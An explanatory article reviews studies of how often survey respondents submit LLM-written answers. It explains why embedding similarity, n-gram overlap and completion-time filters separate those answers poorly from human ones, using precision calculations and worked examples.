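# Why embedding distance, n-gram overlap and response time fail to separate LLM-written from human survey answers

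## How model-written answers enter surveys, and what a filter must do

Respondents to an open-ended survey question type an answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also been able to give the question to a large language model (LLM), a program that produces fluent text on request, and submit its output. Researchers have tried to detect LLM-written answers with three simple measures. Embedding distance measures how much an answer differs in meaning from text that a model wrote in reply to the same question. N-gram overlap is the share of short word sequences in an answer that also appear in such text. Response time is how long the respondent took to answer.

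### Open-ended questions and the people paid to answer them

Researchers use open-ended questions where a list of options would spoil the measurement. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, give the example "Why do you think inflation increased to 8 percent?" A list of causes would suggest answers to respondents, and the researcher would have to know the plausible causes beforehand. With an empty box, people write what comes to mind, including confusions that nobody thought to list. But writing takes more effort than ticking a box, so more people skip the question or answer hastily. An LLM removes that effort, but its answer often doesn't show what the respondent was thinking, which is what the researcher wanted to measure.

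Online platforms supply many survey respondents. On Prolific, a researcher posts a link to a survey in an outside tool such as Qualtrics, sets criteria for who may take it, and offers at least £6 or $8 an hour. The participant answers the survey, returns with a completion code, and is paid once the researcher approves the submission. According to Prolific's guide for researchers, the company verifies each participant's identity but cannot see what people type into an external survey. The identity check therefore does not show who wrote the answers.

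Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) worked similarly from 2005. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* describes small jobs, including surveys, that paid a few cents each. The person who posted a job had 30 days to approve or reject the work before it was approved automatically. Amazon permanently closed the platform on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). The MTurk figures in the research are therefore historical, but they still show what a badly contaminated respondent pool looks like.

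Pay is one obvious motive for using a model. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that participants in scientific surveys get nothing else out of them, and a pasted paragraph earns as much as a thoughtful one. But when Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific participants, the most common reason given was needing help to express their thoughts, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Many also used a model when they found the instructions unclear. Those who never used one tended to call it cheating or a disservice to the research.

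### Four ways of using a model

- **Full generation.** The respondent gives the model the question and submits its text, perhaps after deleting a phrase. An answer whose text comes wholly from a model is LLM-written.
- **Revision.** The respondent writes an answer and has the model correct, polish or translate it. The content is the respondent's and some of the wording is not. Such an answer is LLM-revised.
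- **Partial help.** The respondent asks for ideas, a fact or an explanation of the question, then writes the answer. Someone may also do this for one hard question and answer the rest unaided.
- **A browser agent.** A program that couples a model to the controls of a web browser reads the pages, ticks the boxes, types the answers and submits the survey. The person may do no more than start it.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places these uses on a continuum of increasing automation with no clear breaks. Xu and Malkin deliberately put generation and revision in one category, because a researcher who has only the finished answer cannot tell them apart. This is a problem because a polished version of a real opinion does little harm to most opinion research, while an invented opinion does a lot.

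Agents are easier to set apart in principle. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object to alarms that lump them together with people who consult a chatbot. They also distinguish an agent that completes a survey after a person hands it the link from an agent that lives on a managed panel, where it would need a credible account history and would have to avoid detection over many studies. Published demonstrations, they argue, cover only the easier feat. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

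### Filters and their errors

A filter is a score for each answer or respondent together with a cut-off, beyond which the researcher flags the item. Judging a filter takes ground truth, meaning knowledge of who wrote an answer that does not depend on reading it. Answers from before ChatGPT's release provide it for the human side, and answers that the researcher generated provide it for the model side. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 answers, knows the origin of each, and runs a filter over them:

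| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Human | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The contamination rate is the share of all answers that are LLM-written, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of LLM-written answers that the filter flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human answers that it wrongly flags, here 450 of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are LLM-written, here 800 of 1,250, or 64%. The other 36% of flagged answers are human-written, even though the filter wrongly flags only 5% of human answers.

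Raising the cut-off lowers the false positive rate but lets more LLM-written answers through. To compare filters without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn LLM-written answer scores higher than a randomly drawn human one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones so low that no researcher would use them, so a filter with a respectable AUROC can still catch very few LLM-written answers at a tolerable false positive rate.

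### What 712,930 submissions show

Nearly all estimates of how often respondents use models rely on self-reports or on detection methods that make errors. The exception is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes people's actual ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers started with 767 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. In July and August 2026, they invited these workers to upload their Prolific records as well, without telling them that the earlier donation was the reason for the invitation. Of these, 425 agreed, and 408 had usable records. The researchers then compared the time stamps of the ChatGPT messages with the start and end times of each submission, meaning one worker's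 attempt at one study. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 12,564 had at least one ChatGPT message between their start and end times.

A ChatGPT message sent while a worker is taking a survey may be unrelated to it. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, therefore checked the overlapping exchanges for any content supplied by ChatGPT that the study was trying to get from the participant. Editing text whose substance the worker had already provided did not count. In a check sample of 100 overlapping submissions, the model and the lead author agreed on 88 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76).

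There were 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate showed no detectable trend over more than three years. Yet 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once. Both figures are possible because workers completed about 1,750 studies each on average, so even those who rarely used ChatGPT had many chances to use it once. Only 13.5% of workers had assistance on 2% or more of their submissions.

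Twenty-one workers, 5% of the total, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. They averaged roughly 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Without these workers, the overall rate drops to 0.40%. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted work, about the same as for unassisted work. In all 60 cases where the exchanges showed that the study prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record, researchers approved and paid for the work.

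The 1% rate does not carry over straightforwardly to open-ended answers. The 712,930 submissions include some from studies with only tick boxes, and some that workers abandoned or were screened out of. Free-form answers featured in 57.5% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.6% of all submissions, but nobody knows how many of the 712,930 contained an open-ended question. If a quarter did, the rate among those would be a little over 2%. The share of answers written entirely by an LLM could be lower, however, because a submission counted as assisted if ChatGPT contributed to even part of one answer.

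The sample could also bias the estimate in either direction. Weekly ChatGPT users presumably rely on it more than the average worker, which would push the estimate up. But 76.5% of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the team had no records of that use, which would push the estimate down. Sehgal and colleagues cannot say which effect is larger. They also could not see whether workers pasted ChatGPT's output into their answers.

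### Why other estimates run so much higher

Other researchers have used different methods. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, ran a trained classifier over summaries of scientific abstracts. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) relies on how closely answers resemble model text. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared people's keystrokes with the length of their submissions. Rilla and colleagues logged copying and pasting in a pilot study, and Xu and Malkin combined paste records with people's admissions of model use.

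| Source | Sample | Evidence of use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | about 800 Prolific participants | said they use LLMs on open-ended questions | 34% of people |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | 2,500 Prolific participants | said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% of people asked directly, 14.2% indirectly |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 161 Prolific workers | classifier | about a third of summaries |
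| *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* | surveys from after ChatGPT's release | similarity to model text | roughly 30% of answers |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific pilot | any copying or pasting | 45% of people |
| Asher and colleagues | 928 Prolific participants | pasting or too few keystrokes | about 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific, 49 on MTurk | paste records or admission | 8% and 83.7% of people |
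| Sehgal and colleagues, linked histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific | ChatGPT logs | 1.0% of submissions, 68.4% of people |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether they count people or answers, and only a rate per answer measures contamination. A "have you ever" question covers a person's whole time on the platform. In the linked histories, the rate is 1% if one counts submissions and 68% if one counts people.

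The rate of model use also depends on the task. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so their estimate of one third is fair for that kind of work but poor for questions about someone's own life. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise ranks text-heavy tasks as the highest risk.

False positives also inflate estimates of contamination. A filter with a 5% false positive rate will flag 5% of the answers in a dataset that has no LLM-written ones. Copying and pasting is an especially unreliable sign of LLM use, because people also copy unfamiliar terms to look them up, so the 45% figure is best read as an upper limit.

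Self-reports miss at least some LLM use. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked 31 workers whom strict heuristics had marked as LLM users, 11 admitted it. Embarrassment may not be the main cause, though. Sehgal and colleagues asked most of their 2,500 respondents through a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Respondents see several statements and say only how many are true of them, so adding a sensitive statement raises the average count if it is true of some respondents. This method gave an estimate of 14.2%, compared with 11.3% from direct questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

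Those figures are hard to reconcile with the logs. About 63% of the surveyed pool use ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of such users had ever used it on a study, at least 43% of the whole pool should have said yes. Forgetting could explain a good part of the gap, since a list experiment makes it easier to admit something privately but not to remember it, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in 1,750 studies may not recall doing so. The 68.4% may also be somewhat too high. A worker counts as a user after a single positive label, so a few wrong labels among dozens of overlapping submissions can misclassify a non-user. The 1% figure is much less sensitive to such errors.

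Browser agents seem to be rare outside MTurk. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 1% or less of respondents on every platform except MTurk, where the rate was 11 to 16%. The agents on MTurk looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check it, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

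In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used their own tests. Failure rates ranged from 6% of respondents on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. They also gave the survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% of those failed. With 200 respondents from Prolific, the difference between 2.4% and 6% is not statistically significant. Without the in-person group, the 6% would have been mistaken for the share of respondents who were agents.

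### Why the contamination rate decides whether a filter is usable

The filter in the table of counts had a precision of 64% when a tenth of the answers were LLM-written. Keep its true positive rate (TPR) at 80% and its false positive rate (FPR) at 5%, and change only the contamination rate *c*:

precision = (TPR × *c*) / (TPR × *c* + FPR × (1 − *c*))

A filter's precision means little without knowing what share of the answers are LLM-written. At 30% contamination, the filter's precision is 87%. At 1%, it is 14%, because among 10,000 answers the filter flags 80 of the 100 LLM-written ones and 495 human ones. In a pool like Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample, precision would reach about 99%, but flagging answers at random would already be right 84% of the time.

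*Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) reports a precision of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6% for Prolific's own check for LLM use, which looks at behaviour such as pasting and tab-switching. If both numbers come from the same test, they imply that at least 31% of the test answers were AI-generated. At 1% contamination, the same false positive rate would limit precision to 63%, even if the check caught every AI-generated answer.

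If 1% of survey answers are LLM-written, a filter's true positive rate must be 891 times its false positive rate for 90% of its flags to be correct. A filter that catches 80% of LLM-written answers would therefore have to flag fewer than one in a thousand human answers. A small validation sample cannot show that a false positive rate is this low. If a filter makes no mistakes on 124 human answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and at that rate about 70% of its flags would be on human-written answers.

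## Two studies that measured all three cues

Two research teams have tested embedding distance, n-gram overlap and response time on their own participants. Neither team watched the participants write, so neither had ground truth. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) relied on one reader's judgement and concluded that none of the measures worked as a filter. Xu and Malkin relied on records of pasting and on participants' own admissions, and found that suspected LLM users gave more similar answers, on average, than other participants did. Both findings can be true, because a statistically convincing difference between two averages can still be useless for sorting individual answers.

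### One reader, 800 answers and 32 suspicions

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson studied whether a model can stand in for survey participants from a particular demographic group, not whether participants cheat. They recruited 3,200 people on Prolific in 32 sets of 100, with two sets for each of 16 identities, such as Millennial or Black woman. People in one set had the identity (the in-group), and people in the other did not but answered as if they did (the out-group). The team also collected 100 answers per question and identity from each of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

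Some of the human answers looked as if they came from a model too. One of the authors read the models' answers to the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" and then went through eight sets of human answers, marking the ones that were probably LLM-written:

| Identity | Marked in the in-group, of 100 | Marked in the out-group, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |
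| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| All four | 14 of 400 | 18 of 400 |

That makes 32 of 800 answers, or 4%. The researchers contrasted this with the roughly 30% that Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, had estimated for summaries of scientific abstracts. The researchers speculated that people wanted to answer this question themselves, since many answers were full of emotion and personal anecdote.

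The labels only weakly support that explanation. Out-group participants had no personal experience to draw on, yet the reader marked only four more answers from them than from the in-group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference by the writer's gender was much larger. Men wrote nearly all the answers in the in-group for "man" and the out-group for "woman", and the reader marked 13 of those 200. Women wrote the 200 answers in the two opposite sets, and the reader marked none. Chance would very rarely produce such a split. The authors took it as a sign that women almost never used LLMs here, but the men may also have written more generic answers, which the reader mistook for a model's. Such mistakes could account for the whole 4% if the reader wrongly marked one human answer in 25.

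The team then looked for an automatic way to remove such answers. They tried the distance between embeddings from SBERT, a sentence encoder that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also tried n-gram distance and the time a participant took. All three proved "insufficient as a threshold to filter out LLM responses", so the team left the answers in the dataset.

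They gave no score distributions, cut-offs or error rates, so readers can't tell whether the best filter caught 10% or 70% of the marked answers, or how many human answers it flagged.

The researchers also did not specify what they measured the distances against, which affects which answers a filter flags. One option is a reference set of answers that the researcher has a model write to the same question, where a short distance from the set counts as suspicious. Another is to compare each answer with the other human answers, which picks out unusual ones, but an LLM-written answer may be very ordinary. In their main analysis, the researchers used both the average distance between two groups of answers and the distance to the single closest answer. Any combination of these could lie behind the failed filters. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* is much more explicit.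 That study had models write several answers to each question, some with a prescribed sentiment, and scored each collected answer by its highest similarity to any of them.

If the team did compare participants' answers with its own model answers, its prompts may have been part of the problem. The researchers told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with the given identity and to write one paragraph of four or five sentences. A participant who pastes only the question into ChatGPT gives neither instruction and could easily get a different sort of text.

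It's also unclear whether they treated fast or slow participants as suspicious. Veselovsky and colleagues had used time much more narrowly. They flagged people who finished faster than someone reading 400 words a minute and typing 80 could, and they intended this as a lower bound that would miss most LLM users but rarely accuse anyone wrongly. Under that rule, an 80-word answer takes at least a minute to type. Identifying LLM users is far harder with a cut-off somewhere in the normal range of completion times.

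Full reporting would have been of limited help, because only 32 answers were marked. If a filter had caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from about 34% to 66%. The filter may also have been right where it and the reader disagreed.

This brief report of a failure can't serve as a benchmark, since it covers one question, one labeller and models from 2023. It is still interesting because the same team had found a clear group difference with the same kinds of measure. Across nearly all models and identities, the models' answers were less diverse than the human ones. They lay closer together in the embedding space, and a smaller share of their words and word pairs was rare among the other answers to the question. Even so, the team couldn't find a cut-off that worked.

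### Suspected users on Prolific and Mechanical Turk

Xu and Malkin reported numbers for all three measures. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to take a survey about delivery drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They varied the platform, the length of the survey and the measures against LLM use:

| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected LLM users |
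|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The three Prolific versions differ by only a few people, which could be due to chance. The difference between the platforms on the 5-minute survey is far too large to be chance, and the platforms had the same entry requirements.

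The researchers identified suspected LLM users mostly from paste records. Admissions added little, because the pasting rules had already flagged 17 of the 19 people on MTurk who admitted using an LLM, and nobody on Prolific admitted it. The researchers could not apply these rules to the group for whom they had disabled pasting, so they estimated the 27.5% from the answers and technical records and left that group out of their other comparisons. The remaining 199 people included 46 suspected users and 153 others.

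Both similarity figures come from one open-ended question about what a drone operator should do with recordings of people.

| Measure | Suspected users | Others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity within the group | 0.535 | 0.347 | below .001 |
| Average Jaccard similarity within the group | 0.125 | 0.099 | .008 |
| Median time on the survey | 606.5 seconds | 372.0 seconds | .118 |

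Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Jaccard similarity is the share of words or word sequences in either of two texts that occur in both. Two suspected LLM users shared about one in eight, compared with about one in ten for two other participants.

Most surprisingly, the suspected LLM users took about four minutes longer at the median than the other respondents, so the fastest respondents were the wrong group to search for them. But the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't justify flagging slow respondents either.

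The similarity results look more promising, but Xu and Malkin computed them after sorting people into groups. They compared suspected users' answers with each other, and the remaining answers with each other. Someone filtering a new dataset can't do this, because the filter is supposed to find those groups. That person would need to know how close LLM-written and human answers each come to the same reference set, which averages within each group don't show. Suspected users' answers could closely resemble each other while many human answers resemble them nearly as much.

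The labels are also a problem because they apply to people, while the similarities apply to answers. Someone who pasted a model's text into two boxes may have typed the drone answer unaided, and someone who retyped a model's text would count among the 153 others. Both kinds of mistake would tend to shrink the measured difference, so the true gap between LLM-written and human answers could be larger than the one in the table.

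The difference in platforms biases the comparison in a less predictable direction. About 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, while about 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Flagging everyone on MTurk, without looking at their answers, would catch 89% of the suspected users and only 5% of the others. Any difference between MTurk and Prolific workers will therefore show up in the comparison as a difference between LLM users and everyone else.

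The MTurk and Prolific pools already differed before ChatGPT existed. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, ran one questionnaire on several platforms, with about 400 people each from MTurk and Prolific in January 2021. The MTurk sample scored much higher on neuroticism than the others. MTurk workers also reacted less strongly to a framing problem, in which people choose differently depending on whether the text describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. The strength of that effect (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.355 on MTurk and 0.505 on Prolific. Given these differences, workers on the two platforms may well have written differently about drones in 2025, whether or not they used an LLM.

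There is less reason to think the platform explains the completion times. Esch and colleagues found that times differed notably between MTurk and Pollfish, which surveys people mostly on their phones, but they reported no such difference between MTurk and Prolific. However, they used a different questionnaire, and the MTurk pool had more than four years to change before Xu and Malkin sampled it.

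About 41% of Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, and this difference may have directly affected the similarity scores. Xu and Malkin suggest that some of these participants may have been working together. If one person or team ran several accounts, the answers could resemble each other because the same people produced them, perhaps with the same prompt. Similarity would then partly reflect coordination, and answers from a lone LLM user on Prolific might not show the same similarity.

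MTurk had 41 suspected LLM users and 8 others, and Prolific had 5 suspected users and 145 others. Groups of 8 and 5 are too small to estimate a filter's error rates by comparing suspected users with others on the same platform.

### Why a difference in averages is not a filter

Even if LLM use caused the whole difference between 0.535 and 0.347, the averages alone wouldn't show whether a cut-off between them would work. That also depends on how much scores vary within each group. If individual scores rarely differ from their group's average by more than 0.05, the two groups hardly overlap and almost any cut-off near the middle will work. If they typically differ by 0.19, the gap between the averages is about as large as the variation within each group, and many human answers will score higher than many LLM-written ones.

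Xu and Malkin used the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test that pairs every suspected LLM user with every other participant and counts the pairs in which the suspected user has the higher value. Dividing this count by the number of pairs gives the AUROC. If all 199 people entered the comparison of completion times, there were 46 × 153 = 7,038 pairs. The reported count is 3,061, which is 43% of them, or 57% if the pairs are counted the other way round. Using completion times to guess which of two people used an LLM would therefore be only slightly better than tossing a coin.

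A similar calculation puts a ceiling on the AUROC for Jaccard similarity. The count was 3,214 for Jaccard similarity and 4,241 for cosine similarity on the same question. If both tests covered the same answers, there were at least 4,241 pairs, so the AUROC for Jaccard similarity was at most 3,214 / 4,241, or 0.76. Even this ceiling is generous, because each answer's score came from a comparison with its own group.

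An AUROC of 0.76 is also what one gets from a simple textbook case. Suppose human answers have scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. LLM-written answers follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 1, so the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Write *d* for this gap and Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then:

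AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

Now choose a cut-off. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, it has to sit at 1.645, because 5% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. The average LLM-written answer scores 1, well short of the cut-off. To be flagged, an LLM-written answer has to score at least 0.645 standard deviations above the average for its own kind, and only 26% do:

true positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − *d*) = 1 − Φ(0.645) = 26%

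In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 4% of them LLM-written (the share that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's reader marked), the filter would flag 104 of the 400 LLM-written answers and 480 of the 9,600 human ones. Only 18% of the flagged answers would be LLM-written. A researcher who deleted every flagged answer would lose more than four human answers for each LLM-written one, and 296 LLM-written answers would remain.

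Wider gaps help, though less than one might expect. The table keeps the contamination rate at 4% and gives the results for two false positive rates:

| Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Precision | Caught at 1% false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 18% | 9% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 35% | 37% | 61% |
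| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 43% | 75% | 76% |

A stricter cut-off raises precision, but it makes a weak filter miss most of the LLM-written answers it would otherwise catch. If the average scores of human and LLM-written answers were one standard deviation apart, a cut-off strict enough to make nine in ten flags correct would catch only about one LLM-written answer in a million.

A p-value does not show how well a cue would work as a filter. It comes from a test of whether the averages (or ranks) of two groups differ by more than chance would produce, and with enough people even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For groups of 46 and 153, a gap of half a standard deviation would typically give a p-value of about .003. That result is publishable, but a filter based on the same gap (the table's first row) catches only 13% of LLM-written answers, and nine in ten of the answers it flags are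 human. Collecting more data would lower the p-value without changing the overlap between the groups.

Real scores may not follow the bell curves assumed in the example, so a filter with measured error rates is a useful check. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested its filter on answers whose source was known. The human answers came from three surveys that predate 2020, and AI agents filled in the same surveys while imitating individual respondents. The filter looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, and its average AUROC was 0.75. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 27.7% of the agents, very close to the 26% in the example. If agents made up 4% of respondents, about 19% of those it flagged would be agents.

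The bell curves matched the results less closely at stricter cut-offs and for individual surveys. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 15.5% of the agents, compared with 9% in the example. On a survey about researchers' use of social media, the filter's AUROC was 0.69. If the scores followed bell curves with that much overlap, the filter would catch about 17% of the agents at a false positive rate of 5%, but Wang and colleagues measured 10.5%.

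## Embedding distance

A filter based on embedding distance flags answers that mean nearly the same as a model's reply to the question. It takes little work to set up, because the researcher needs only some model answers to compare with, not examples of LLM-written answers from respondents.

### From an answer to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the survey question to one or more models and keep their answers as the reference set.
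2. Run every reference and every collected answer through a sentence encoder such as SBERT to get a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each collected answer and each reference.
4. Reduce these similarities to one score per answer, either the highest (the nearest neighbour) or the average.
5. Choose a cut-off and flag every answer that scores above it.

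For two vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

embedding distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The dot product *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors. The length of *a*, written ‖*a*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose a survey asks "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" and an imaginary encoder produces only three numbers per text: how much it is about clean and safe streets, about public transport, and about earning a living. (The numbers from a real encoder have no such readable meaning.) The researcher has two references. Reference A praises cleaner, safer streets and calls for better public transport, and its vector is (4, 3, 0). Reference B also praises the streets but worries about traders, and its vector is (3, 0, 4). Three answers come in:

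| Answer | Writer | Vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Fewer cars would mean cleaner air and safer streets, provided that buses improve." | LLM, given only the question | (2, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| "yes the air is filthy and kids nearly get run over, but sort the buses out first" | Person | (3, 3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| "I'm a plumber and I can't take a boiler on the tram. A ban would finish me." | LLM, asked to answer as a plumber | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

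The cosine similarity between the person's answer and reference A is (3×4 + 3×3 + 0×0) / (√18 × 5) = 21 / 21.2 = 0.99.

If the score is the highest similarity and the cut-off is 0.9, the filter flags the person and the LLM that saw only the question, but misses the plumber. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the person has the highest score. The average similarity works a little better here, because a cut-off of 0.73 flags only the LLM's plain answer. But it still misses the plumber's answer, and any cut-off low enough to catch that one would flag all three.

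### Encoders mostly measure what a text is about

The person in the example scored so high because encoders are built to ignore most of what made that answer look human. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually train encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together. One common method uses three texts at a time: an anchor, a text that means much the same, and a text that doesn't. Training adjusts the encoder until the anchor lies closer to the text with the similar meaning than to the other one. If a person and a model make the same point, a good encoder should place their answers close together.

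Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of near-exact paraphrases that differed in one feature of style, such as active or passive voice, formality, or the use of emojis. On all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular SBERT model, paired texts had an average similarity of 0.88. This suited the researchers, who wanted the content to stay the same, but it is a problem for detecting LLM-written answers, because a person who happens to make the same points as a reference answer in quite a different style could easily score above 0.8.

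Encoders of this kind are also poor at recognising authors. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets about style. One type of task uses the cosine similarity of two texts to predict whether they share a label, such as their author. The same SBERT model had an AUROC of 0.60 when the researchers compared all texts with each other and 0.64 on pairs fixed in advance. The best encoders trained specifically on style reached 0.65 and 0.73. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top models on a leading benchmark for general-purpose embeddings, reached 0.52 and 0.53, so switching to a stronger general encoder may not help. These scores don't measure how well a survey filter would work, because many of the tasks compare human authors with each other, and a model's prose may differ more from a person's than two people's prose does.

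A survey makes the problem harder because everyone writes about the same thing. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) tried to tell pairs of Reddit comments by one author from pairs by two authors. Cosine similarity between embeddings from RoBERTa, a general language model not yet trained for the task, gave an AUROC of 0.61 when the two authors' comments came from random places, 0.57 when they came from the same forum, and 0.53 when they came from the same conversation. Most of its small advantage over chance therefore came from differences in topic. Survey answers resemble the same-conversation case, since they all respond to one prompt.

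Respondents also tend to repeat the question's wording, which brings their answers closer to each other and to the references. Researchers can remove some of this effect by deleting words that repeat the question, but the answers will still share its subject. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, deleted explicit identity words such as "woman" before comparing answers, so that the identity in the question would not create differences by itself.

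### Why sameness does not identify an answer

Embedding distance seems promising largely because of the well-supported finding that models' answers to a question are more alike than people's. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with model-generated text. The model answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly on sensitive questions about social groups. According to Zulkey, people used more concrete and emotional language, including more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' language was neutral and abstract.

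Wang and colleagues also found little variety in LLM answers. When they sorted answers into five categories, for example by how challenging they made life sound, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected LLM users also gave more similar answers than other participants did.

However, sameness describes how close a group's answers are to each other, so a single answer can't have it. A filter can only measure whether an answer lies where the models' answers cluster, and many human answers may lie there too.

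Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are LLM-written, and 90 of those 100 give the same two reasons for the same view, while only 135 of the 900 human answers (15%) do. The LLM-written answers are far more uniform than the human ones, but 60% of the answers in the cluster that gives those reasons are human. A filter that flags the whole cluster has a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 15% and a precision of 40%.

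Such a filter wrongly flags the human respondents with the most ordinary opinions, or at least the opinions that appear most often in model output. It is much less likely to flag someone who is rude, confused or has an odd story to tell.

### Guessing the respondent's model and prompt

The reference set contains only the LLM answers the researcher thought to generate. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, by Dapeng Zhang, Marina Katoh and Weiping Pei, used references from four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) and none from Google's or Anthropic's models. One of its surveys dates from July 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so those respondents could not have used all four.

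The prompt is harder to guess than the model. A respondent may paste the question alone, ask for two casual sentences, or mention a job, a child or an illness that the model then works into the answer. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 short personas written by crowd workers, with details such as a cat named George. The answers spread out more by one SBERT measure, because GPT-4 often included extra details about the persona. Respondents may add such details only to get an answer that fits them, but the details still move the text away from the references.

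Zhang, Katoh and Pei describe an extreme case in which a respondent submitted a chatbot's message saying it was "glad to assist" and asking for the question, which the respondent had apparently forgotten to paste. The answer was clearly LLM-written, yet its similarity score was −0.07. The researchers suggest using very low scores to find irrelevant answers like this one. That would be useful for general quality control, but people also write irrelevant answers, so a low score is weak evidence of who wrote the text.

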